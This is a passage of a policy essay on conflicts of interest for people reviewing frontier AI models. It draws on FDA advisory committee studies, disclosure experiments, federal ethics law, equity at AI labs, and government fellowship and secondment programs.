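Advisers to the FDA have long treated intellectual bias and financial conflicts as separate problems. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* makes the same distinction, using "intellectual bias" for a member who is already convinced about an issue. Li warned in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) that the harm from bias in financial regulation might well outweigh the benefit of expertise, but said nobody yet knew whether it did.

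Intellectual closeness can make a reviewer harsher. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, and across 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) also discusses this result. People who know a subject well can see more of what is wrong with a proposal. Personal closeness seems to have the opposite effect. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid, reviewers of neuroscience papers favored authors closer to them in the network of co-authors, by about 0.11 points per step on a four-point scale.

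A reviewer who used to work at an AI lab usually has both kinds of closeness. They know where the company's method tends to fail, which encourages harsh judgments, but they also have friends who worked on it, which encourages mild ones. A board can't assume that these effects cancel out.

### Money and votes at the FDA

Better evidence on financial ties comes from the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts who vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice.

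*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but recusals were rare. The paper's analysis of votes covered 76 meetings about particular products. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

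In the table, a figure above 1 means members with the tie were more likely to favor the drug's maker. Pham-Kanter's ranges are approximate and were calculated from the published p-values.

| Tie | Study | Effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
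| To the maker only | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.49 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| To the maker and its competitors | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the maker only | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 |

Relative risks and odds ratios aren't directly comparable. A relative risk of 1.20 means a member was 20% more likely to vote for the drug. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of supporting the maker, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean a chance of about 69% for a member with ties, and a ratio of 4.97 would mean about 88%.

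Lurie and colleagues' figure for ties to the drug's maker is based on only 11 meetings, so it is weak evidence either way. Their result for ties to competitors is odd, because members with those ties should have gained if the drug failed. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any industry tie might indicate a friendlier attitude to drug companies in general.

Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties bias members while ties to several firms don't. The evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks, because the range for members with several ties includes 1.49, the estimate for members with one, so both groups could be equally biased. The result for advisory boards is more striking, but a company may invite doctors who already like its drug, in which case serving on the board didn't cause their opinion.

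Votes from members with conflicts of interest rarely changed a committee's recommendation. Lurie and colleagues recalculated the results without those members. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, but no recommendation changed. They also described a 2005 meeting outside their sample, on three painkillers. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

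*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a study in which Joseph Golec and James Cooper compared FDA advisory committees' votes with what investors expected. Committees with conflicts made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised the market. They recommended approval 70.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for committees without conflicts. These results are somewhat reassuring about outcomes, but investors could have known about the conflicts and expected a favorable vote, in which case a biased vote wouldn't have surprised them.

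Unlike Li's study of the NIH, none of this research compares the harm from conflicts with the value of the conflicted members' expertise. Analyzing votes also leaves out anything a member does to persuade the others.

Members who are supposed to represent the public can have conflicts of interest too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the maker of the drug under review. They didn't test whether these ties changed votes, but an AI board that recruits lay members from hospitals or charities should still ask who funds those organizations.

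### How the FDA grants waivers

Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist took part in a meeting about the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

The FDA can avoid this by granting a waiver. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, in 2006 the agency considered whether the financial interest was so small that it was unlikely to affect the member's integrity, and whether the need for the member outweighed the conflict. At that time, it automatically excluded members who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, in an affected company. A 2007 law limited the number of waivers, and a 2012 law removed the limit.

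The FDA's test, which weighs the need for an expert against the conflict, is looser than the NIH's rule, which allows a waiver only as a last resort. An AI board that used the FDA's test could persuade itself to grant a waiver whenever a famous expert was available, even if a less famous one without a conflict would do.

The FDA also issues "Section 502" waivers for ties that only create an appearance of bias, such as active involvement in a group that the drug's maker funds. Kanter and Mankowitz report that the FDA issues these waivers at 27% of meetings and has never published them, although it publishes waivers for formal conflicts.

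In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that employees of drug companies and other regulated firms would no longer serve as official committee members where the law let the agency exclude them. This probably changed few results, because industry representatives on drug committees had no vote. That summer the FDA also held panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause outside the committee system, where the usual waiver and disclosure rules didn't apply. The rules on appearances of conflict changed less, and in October 2026 Kanter and Mankowitz were still urging the agency to finish guidance it had drafted in 2016.

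### Whether disclosure corrects bias

Disclosing a conflict seems easier than excluding the expert, but it may not fully correct for the bias. In Li's model, a committee that knows the size of B can discount the advice by the right amount. The best-known experiment suggests that people don't discount enough, and that disclosure can make advisers more biased.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Advisers who earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the volunteer didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 if the volunteer did. Volunteers who knew about the incentive made some allowance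 for the bias, but they still guessed about $18, compared with about $17 among those who didn't know.

Advisers who have given a warning may feel free to exaggerate, an effect called moral license. They may also inflate the figure strategically, to make up for the discount they expect. The same researchers found similar effects in further experiments in 2011. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

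Other studies of disclosure are less discouraging. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) state their finding in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict, and more of them declined when they would have to disclose it. A disclosure requirement may therefore work best before people join a board, by giving them a reason to sell an investment or refuse a fee.

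A trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tested whether experts use disclosures. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned which peer reviewers saw the authors' declarations of interest. Across about 3,000 reviews, the declarations made no significant difference to how reviewers rated the papers. Experts, like the people guessing at coins, may not know how much to adjust for a conflict of interest.

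The FDA's experience also suggests that disclosure rules change what members report more than what they do. After new guidance in 2002, members gave much more detail about the type and value of their conflicts, but Lurie and colleagues found little change in how many had conflicts or stepped aside. The guidance didn't require members to name the competitor involved, and the share of conflicts for which the FDA named it fell from 54% to 1%.

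An AI board therefore shouldn't assume that publishing a declaration of a conflict removes the harm. The chair or a staff member, rather than the reviewer, could tell the board about each reviewer's conflicts before the meeting. Members could then write down their own opinions before hearing the reviewer's advice.

### The EPA's ban on grant holders

Conflict rules can also change which opinions a board hears. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone receiving an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three of its scientific committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years, and that this made their independence doubtful.

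The argument had some force, since scientists who depend on an agency's money may hesitate to criticize it. But the ban fell almost entirely on university researchers, who hold most of the grants. It exempted state, local and tribal agencies, and it didn't apply to people funded by companies the EPA regulates. Some academics gave up their seats or lost them. Pruitt appointed more people from industry and state government, and the new chair he chose for the Science Advisory Board was a Texas state toxicologist who had criticized strict air pollution rules.

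Federal courts ruled against the directive in 2020. A judge in New York struck the ban down because the EPA hadn't given a reasoned explanation for abandoning its long-standing practice of letting grant holders serve. An appeals court in Washington also faulted the lack of explanation, and the EPA dropped the policy. The courts didn't decide that an agency may never exclude grant holders. In 2021, a later administrator dismissed all the members of two of the main committees and restarted the selection process.

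An AI board could make the same mistake in either direction. If it excluded everyone who had taken money from an AI company but ignored grants from charities that fund work on AI dangers, it would mostly remove people who are comfortable with the technology. If it excluded only the people who had received those grants, it would mostly remove people who are worried about it. Before adopting a rule, the board could apply it to a list of likely candidates and check whether nearly everyone removed holds the same view. If so, the board should have to explain why that kind of money is more dangerous than the kind the rule allows.

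### What carries over to AI boards

Li's results support letting people review work in their own specialty. They also suggest looking for experts who are close to the work because they have studied the method, rather than because they work for the company that uses it. The 3% figure doesn't apply to small AI boards, because they couldn't make up for a missing insider as easily as an NIH panel can.

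Mistakes by AI boards are also more serious than mistakes by funders. Backing a weak project wastes a grant, but approving a dangerous training run may cause harm that the board can't undo. A board should therefore demand more before it says yes, and this stricter standard makes expertise more necessary and bias less tolerable. In the earlier example, if the committee raises U from 60 to 80, the outsider never recommends anything, because the outsider's best estimate can't exceed 75. An insider with a bias of 20, who was very useful before, now recommends everything above 60. Those proposals average exactly 80, so the advice is worth nothing.

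The FDA results suggest ranking financial ties by kind. A reviewer who advises only the company under review seems a much bigger risk than one with a minor tie. Ties to several companies are less reassuring for AI than they may be for drugs. They could make a reviewer even-handed between OpenAI and Google, but a safety board mainly decides whether to restrict a company for the public's sake, and someone who earns money from every lab could still favor the industry.

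It is also risky to rely on the finding that conflicts didn't reverse the recommendations in Lurie and colleagues' sample of FDA meetings. Those meetings typically had nine committee members and four voting consultants, most of them without conflicts. On an AI board with two specialists, one biased reviewer could decide the technical question alone.

### A study that could settle the question

Boudreau notes in a review of randomized experiments in scientific evaluation that peer review has rarely been tested this way. AI is unusually well suited to such tests because researchers can build cases with known answers. They could train small models with hidden faults, write up each one as a company would, and mix these reports with reports on sound models. Reviewers would then decide which models to approve.

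The researchers would recruit people with and without recent experience at a lab, and with and without financial ties. Since they can't assign past careers at random, they could randomly change the company's name on a report. If former Anthropic employees approve a faulty model more often when the report carries Anthropic's name than when the same report carries a rival's, the difference measures their bias. How well they distinguish faulty models from sound ones, whatever the name, measures their expertise. The researchers could then compare the former employees' overall error rate with that of outsiders.

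The study would need about 350 judgments under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 60% to 70%. Twenty reviewers could provide these if each judged 18 reports under each name. In practice the study would need more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. It also couldn't show any reviewer the same report under both names.

Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may behave better than they would when a real release and a friend's bonus are at stake. A government institute or evaluator could reduce this problem by adding a few prepared cases to its ordinary work, with staff agreeing to this in advance. It could also test outside experts this way before relying on them, and tell each one which faults they missed.

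## Can a reviewer hold shares in an AI company?

Many people who could review frontier AI own shares in a company that builds it, because AI companies pay their staff partly in equity. A board could require reviewers to sell their shares, which can take minutes if the company is listed. But reviewers with private shares may need the company's permission to sell and then wait months for a buyer, so a ban on holding shares may exclude people who are willing to sell.

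### How AI companies pay in equity

A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share after they have stayed for a set time. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. OpenAI has also granted profit units, which Victor and Woo describe as essentially rights to the company's future profits (*OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*).

When bad news lowers a company's share price, options lose a larger percentage of their value than other kinds of equity. If a share is worth $80, using an option to buy it at $60 gains the holder $20. A 1% fall in the share price cuts that gain by 80 cents, or 4%. A board that asks only how many shares a candidate owns could miss this exposure, so it should ask about each kind of equity separately.

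Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. People who leave normally lose the part that hasn't vested and keep the rest, though they often have only a few months to buy shares with their options. A researcher who left a lab two years ago may therefore still have most of their wealth in its equity.

The company may also keep some power over former staff. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees could have lost their vested equity for criticizing the company. A reviewer bound by such terms would have had a strong reason not to criticize OpenAI.

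### Why private shares are hard to sell

OpenAI (2025) warns that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. This includes pledging shares, for example as security for a loan. According to Anthropic (2026), before the company listed, any sale of its shares that its board hadn't approved was also void, as was any transfer to a special purpose vehicle, a company that investors set up to hold the shares for them.

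These limits aren't unusual. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) noted that most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, often with a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its investors buy the shares before an outsider can.

Former employees therefore tend to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organizes. Fortune (2024) reported that sellers in a 2024 sale of OpenAI shares had to have received their stock units more than two years earlier and could sell up to $10 million each. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees had priority over former ones. The next year, Fortune (2025) reported a sale open to current and former staff who had spent at least two years at the company.

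The sums have since grown. According to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), more than 600 people took part in a sale that closed in October 2025, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff (CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*).

A former OpenAI researcher who wants to join a review board can thus probably sell their shares eventually, but OpenAI decides when, how many, and whether former staff have to wait behind current ones. This is awkward because the researcher needs a favor from a company they are about to review. It would be better if companies promised in advance to buy the shares of anyone who joins a recognized review body, at the price of the latest sale. If 20 reviewers each held $2 million in shares, this would cost $40 million,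 less than 1% of what OpenAI spent in August.

The price is uncertain too. OpenAI's August purchase valued the company at $852 billion. In September it sought new investment at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and by December it had cut that target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A stake worth $2 million at the August price would be worth about $2.9 million at the December target, ignoring any new shares. A candidate who has to sell early could make much less money than colleagues who stayed, and one who keeps the stake can't say exactly what it is worth.

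### What a stock market listing changes

As of December 2026, most of the large American developers are public companies or belong to one. Google's parent, Meta and Microsoft listed years ago, and SpaceX went public in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI is the main exception. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). EconoTimes reported that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

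Once a company is listed, its shares have a public price and owners can sell without asking the company to find a buyer, but lock-up agreements can delay some sales. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. For the rest, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the first release dates as 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with further releases after each earnings report over the next year. A former Anthropic researcher who joins a board this month could still own much of their stake well into 2027.

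A board could appoint such a person on condition that they sell each batch of shares as soon as it becomes available. Until they had sold the last batch, they would not work on Anthropic's cases, and probably not on its competitors' cases either.

Listed shares also create a temptation that private shares mostly don't, because a reviewer who learns that an important release will be late could sell before the public finds out. Insider trading law forbids this, but it also complicates honest sales. A reviewer who sells after reading secret test results may have to prove that the results weren't the reason. New reviewers should therefore sell their shares, or commit to a fixed schedule of sales, before they see anything confidential.

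### The American rule for federal officials

The main American law on officials' investments is 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute. It forbids an executive branch employee to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. Those interests include the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, or a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

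The law applies to full-time staff and to special government employees, temporary officials whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. It doesn't forbid them to own shares, and they can recuse themselves from matters that would affect those shares. But someone whose whole job is reviewing frontier models might have to recuse themselves from most of the work.

The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the law, exempts small holdings of publicly traded securities. In 2002 it set the limit at $15,000 for a matter involving a specific company, such as the review of one model. For a broader matter, such as a rule for all frontier developers, the limits were $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on their second day of trading, according to MarketWatch. At that price, an official could own 169 shares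 and still review an Anthropic model under the $15,000 limit.

Private shares don't qualify for this exemption, however few the official owns. One good reason is that it is hard to check whether a private holding is below the limit. As a result, $1,000 of OpenAI shares is a bigger legal obstacle to reviewing OpenAI than $14,000 of Anthropic shares is to reviewing Anthropic.

An official with a larger or private holding can ask for a waiver, but must first disclose the interest in full. The person who appointed them must then decide, in writing, that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. Special government employees on advisory committees can also get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the possible conflict. The FDA's looser test for its advisers follows this second provision.

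A full-time official who has to sell shares can first ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. With the certificate, an official who reinvests the proceeds in US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days owes no capital gains tax until they sell the new investments. The tax can be large for early employees, whose shares may have cost almost nothing. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on a $2 million gain would be $476,000.

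Special government employees and members of private boards can't use these certificates. A part-time reviewer would therefore pay more to remove a conflict than a full-time one, even though the part-time job pays less. Congress could fix this by extending the certificates to anyone who sells shares to join a recognized review body.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ban

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules are stricter than the general law. The Commission keeps a list of companies, including those that own or apply to build nuclear power plants, and forbids many of its employees to own securities issued by any company on the list. The ban also covers those employees' spouses and minor children, and it applies whether or not the employee works on cases involving the company.

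Such a ban would be easy to run in AI, since the list of frontier developers would be short. It would also keep a small board from losing members to recusal whenever a case came up. But it would cost AI experts more than nuclear engineers, who can usually replace shares in a power company with another investment and lose little. An AI researcher may have to give up a stake that could triple in value. Augment reports that Anthropic's staff sold shares in April 2026 at a company valuation of $350 billion. At the offering price in November, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion.

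A ban would also need an exception for people who want to sell their shares but can't. Otherwise it would exclude some former OpenAI employees until the company holds its next tender offer or goes public.

### The waivers for David Sacks

In March 2025 the White House granted two conflict-of-interest waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was an unpaid special government employee. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own.

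*Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports that, according to the waivers, Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. The crypto waiver, as quoted by The Lever, covers "particular matters of general applicability". That wording allowed Sacks to work on policy for the whole industry, but not to decide a case about one company in which he had a stake.

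In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators complained that Sacks's financial disclosure form wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check the facts in his crypto waiver. Their complaint was reasonable, because the waiver test depends on the size of his remaining holdings.

Sacks also kept a role at Craft Ventures. Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, described how Vultron, an AI startup, advertised its link to him when it announced a $22 million funding round that July. Craft invested in the round. An official who sells old investments can still gain from new ones their firm makes.

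In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking whether Sacks had stayed too long in his temporary job as a special government employee. He later said the job had ended because of the 130-day limit, according to AI Directory.

Sacks made policy and didn't review models, but officials could apply the same test to a reviewer. They may compare an interest with the person's total wealth when judging whether it is substantial. This makes some sense, since $2 million matters less to a billionaire than to a researcher who owns little else, but it also lets the richest candidates keep the largest stakes. An AI board could avoid this by setting a maximum in dollars, and it should publish the remaining holdings together with the waiver.

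### What a delay costs a shareholder

Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of shares in an AI company and has to decide whether to delay its next model. If the delay lowered the company's value by 1%, the reviewer would lose $20,000. A reviewer with $2 million of shares in a rival would gain $20,000 if the delay raised the rival's value by 1%.

The table adds a safety rule that would apply to both companies and lower the value of each by 1%.

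| Reviewer's holding | Delay to Company A's model | Safety rule for both companies |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million in Company A | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| $2 million in Company B | +$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| $2 million in each | $0 | −$40,000 |
| $15,000 in Company A | −$150 | −$150 |
| $500,000 in an index fund with 2% in each company | $0 | −$200 |

If a reviewer holds equal stakes in two competing AI companies, a decision against one company's model lowers the value of one stake but raises the value of the other by the same amount. A rule that hurts the whole industry lowers the value of both, so the reviewer loses twice as much as they would with a stake in only one company.

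The expected cost to the reviewer also depends on their influence. If their advice raises the chance of a delay from 40% to 60%, it costs them $4,000 on average (20% of $20,000), as much as the NIH pays a reviewer for 20 days of meetings. On a small board where one specialist's advice decides the outcome, the expected cost would be close to the full $20,000.

A delay could also reduce the value of the shares by much more than 1%. If a private company were about to list, delaying a model might postpone the listing or lower the share price. A 10% fall would cost the same reviewer $200,000.

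Ordinary price movements can be far larger than any of these amounts. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.30 on the second, so a $2 million stake lost about $180,000 in a day. But the $20,000 creates an incentive because it depends on the reviewer's own advice, while market swings are outside their control.

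These sums show how much a reviewer could gain or lose. The FDA's voting records suggest that exclusive financial ties influence votes, but nobody has measured how far a given sum would shift the judgment of someone reviewing frontier AI.

### Which remedies remove the incentive

| Remedy | Does it remove the financial incentive? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Yes, once it is complete | Private shares need the company's consent, and the seller misses later gains |
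| Forfeiture (giving up the shares for nothing) | Yes | Few people would agree |
| Blind trust | Only after the trustee sells the original shares | The reviewer knows what went in |
| Pledge to charity | Mostly, if it is binding and covers the whole holding | The reviewer may care how much the charity receives |
| Recusal | No, but the reviewer can't act on it in that case | The board loses the expert |
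| Disclosure | No | Other members have to guess how much to discount the advice |

A blind trust gives an independent trustee control of someone's investments and stops the owner from learning what the trustee buys and sells. It works well for a varied portfolio that the trustee can sell and replace, but it does little for a reviewer who holds shares from a former job at OpenAI. The trustee can't sell those shares freely either, so the reviewer will rightly assume that the trust still holds them.

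A pledge to charity is more promising for private shares, because the reviewer can give up the profit before anyone can sell. The pledge should be legally binding, since a reviewer could abandon an informal promise if the shares became very valuable. OpenAI might treat a binding pledge as a transfer that needs its consent. American donors can often deduct the market value of donated shares, so a higher price could still reduce the reviewer's taxes. A reviewer who pledges the money to a charity they founded may also be almost as eager for the price to rise as they were before. Giving the shares to an unconnected charity before the first case would solve most of these problems.

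A company could also agree to buy the shares at a fixed price and pay later. The reviewer would then be owed, say, $2 million, even if a model was released late. They would still need the company to survive long enough to pay, which is a much smaller concern with a large company than with a struggling startup.

Recusal is the least burdensome remedy for someone with a stake in only one company. It also has to cover that company's rivals, as the example shows, so a member of a board that reviews six competing companies may be left with nothing to do. Disclosure is worth requiring in every case, but the experiments on advisers give little reason to think it corrects the bias by itself.

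Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors through special shares that carry no economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". A company that creates its own review board could likewise give members authority without a financial stake by paying them a fixed fee, with no shares or options.

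### Lead auditors and index funds

Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity, because many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Lead auditors would also have to disclose indirect conflicts, and everyone else on the audit would disclose any shares they own. Brundage and colleagues also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

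The stricter rule for leads seems right, but it covers only shares in the company under audit. A lead auditor with $2 million in a rival could stay on the audit and would gain from a harsh report. Voting members of a board, like lead auditors, should have no direct stake in any frontier developer. The milder rule suits people who answer technical questions and then leave.

Indirect holdings are harder to settle. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may own part of an AI company through a fund or through another company that has invested in it. They say the field still needs detailed standards for these cases and suggest adapting existing guidance on auditors' investments.

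Shares in another technology company can be a serious conflict of interest. Dina reported that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. A reviewer with Google shares therefore has a financial interest in Anthropic's success and a larger one in the success of Google's own models. A board should treat Google shares as a direct stake in a frontier developer. It should probably treat Amazon shares the same way, since Amazon also builds models and sells computing to AI companies.

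Broad index funds are a much smaller problem. Now that Anthropic is on the stock market, these funds and the retirement plans that use them may soon own its shares, according to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026). In the example, a $500,000 holding in a fund exposed the reviewer to a loss of only $200 from a rule that hit both companies. Federal ethics rules fully exempt diversified mutual funds but limit the exemption for funds that concentrate on one industry. An AI board could do the same, letting members keep an ordinary pension but not a large holding in a fund of AI stocks.

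The exemption would leave one conflict in place. A decision that made investors worry about AI in general could lower the whole market, including shares in companies that have never trained a model. Stan reported that worries about AI helped push American indexes to a seven-month low on the day Anthropic listed. A reviewer with $500,000 in an index fund would lose $10,000 if the market fell by 2%. But a ban on index funds would exclude most people with a private pension, and few decisions about a single model would move the market that far.

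## Can people lent or paid for by industry review it?

A reviewer still depends on an AI company if it pays their salary or is keeping a job open for them, even if they have sold all their shares in it. Governments borrow technologists on these terms because they can't match industry pay. Whether a borrowed technologist can safely review AI depends on who pays them, who directs their work and where they expect to work next.

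| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Likely next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow | A foundation, sometimes with industry money | The office that hosts the fellow | Government, a think tank or industry |
| Secondee | The company | The government body | Back at the company |
| Temporary official on leave from a company | The government, though company stock may keep vesting | The government | Usually back at the company |
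| Former employee hired outright | The government | The government | Unknown, possibly another AI company |

A reviewer's next job may matter more than who pays them now, though pay is more visible. An official on unpaid leave from a company gets no salary from it, but a manager there may decide their next promotion. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited from several labs and seems to hire most people outright.

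### Fellows and the 2023 dispute over their funders

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, pays fellows who know about emerging technology to work in government. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Department of War and a national commission on biotechnology among the fellows' hosts. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon wants subject expertise, but coursework or policy writing can count. A fellow who is good at briefing a senator may therefore be unable to judge a training run.

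In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, was supporting Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows shifted lawmakers' attention from present harms to hypothetical catastrophes, and suspected that the resulting rules would suit the leading labs. Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

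Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mostly pass on other people's donations, so the list of grantmakers doesn't show how much of the money came from people with a stake in AI.

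Supporters of these fellowships can reply that the host office supervises the fellow and can ignore their advice. That is less reassuring if the fellow is the only person in the office who understands AI. A funder can also influence the office without giving instructions, by supporting programs whose fellows already share its concerns.

Industry funding was more direct in another case. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. TechCongress, another nonprofit, has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. The main concern is the fellows' influence on the agenda, since neither program gives them a formal vote on whether a company may release a model.

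The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, but not from for-profit companies. Assignments last up to two years and can be extended to four, and the agency and the lender agree on how to split the salary. An AI board could use the act to borrow a professor, and perhaps someone from a nonprofit evaluator, but would still have to check each person's own ties to the labs.

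### Secondees on company pay

American law generally forbids anyone except the government to pay an official for government work, but a company may pay special government employees who receive no government salary. The law can therefore allow a company to pay the whole salary of someone it lends to the government, but forbid it to top up a paid official's salary. In a 1986 letter, the Justice Department considered a program in which companies would nominate and pay staff for one-year government terms.

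The rules of the Pentagon's exchange program with industry show how a government can limit the risks. Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) says that company participants must disclose their finances and may not see non-public information of business value. They can't supervise Pentagon employees, or do work that only officials should do, unless the secretary asks for it. Companies can't recover the participants' salaries through federal contracts.

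The rule on business information would prevent a secondee from learning a rival's secrets. It would also keep secondees out of most AI reviews, because a model's unpublished test results and training methods are valuable business information. A board that copied the rule could use secondees only for work that didn't involve real cases.

### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration announced the US Tech Force in December 2025, after pushing more than 20,000 technologists out of government. It planned to recruit about 1,000 people at first, mostly early in their careers, for two-year jobs. According to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025), some would be on leave from private companies.

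Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that the program, run by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), was seeking more than 100 managers from over 20 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Partner companies nominate employees for temporary service. OPM says they also provide training and help create paths into the private sector for people who finish the program.

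In March the Justice Department decided that people on leave to work in government can keep receiving stock they had already earned as it vests. Its opinion, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), gives the example of an employee who received restricted stock units in December 2024 that vest in equal quarterly installments over three years. If the employee joins an agency for a year in January 2026, a third of the units vest during the government job.

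The department reasoned that the company had awarded the stock for earlier work, before anyone discussed government service. A new grant during that service, or a discretionary one around the time of the nomination, might count as illegal pay. The department advised companies to make any discretionary grants before they decide whom to nominate.

That reasoning may be right about the reward, but the company still has some power over the official. The stock vests only while the person remains an employee, and in the example another third has yet to vest when they return. An official who angers the company could lose the job and the rest of the stock.

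The opinion also depends on assumptions that wouldn't fit an AI review board. OPM told the department to assume that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their home company, and would work on technical projects rather than make policy. Someone on leave from OpenAI would have to stay out of OpenAI's cases, and probably its competitors' cases. The department considered a large listed company and set aside the question of startups, so its reasoning applies better to Microsoft than to OpenAI.

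In June the Pentagon advertised its own branch of the program as a way for young recruits to get access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). This shows how a technical job can expand into the kind of work that OPM said people on leave from companies wouldn't do, though it doesn't necessarily contradict OPM, because many of the Pentagon's recruits won't be on leave from a company.

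### The Army's technology executives

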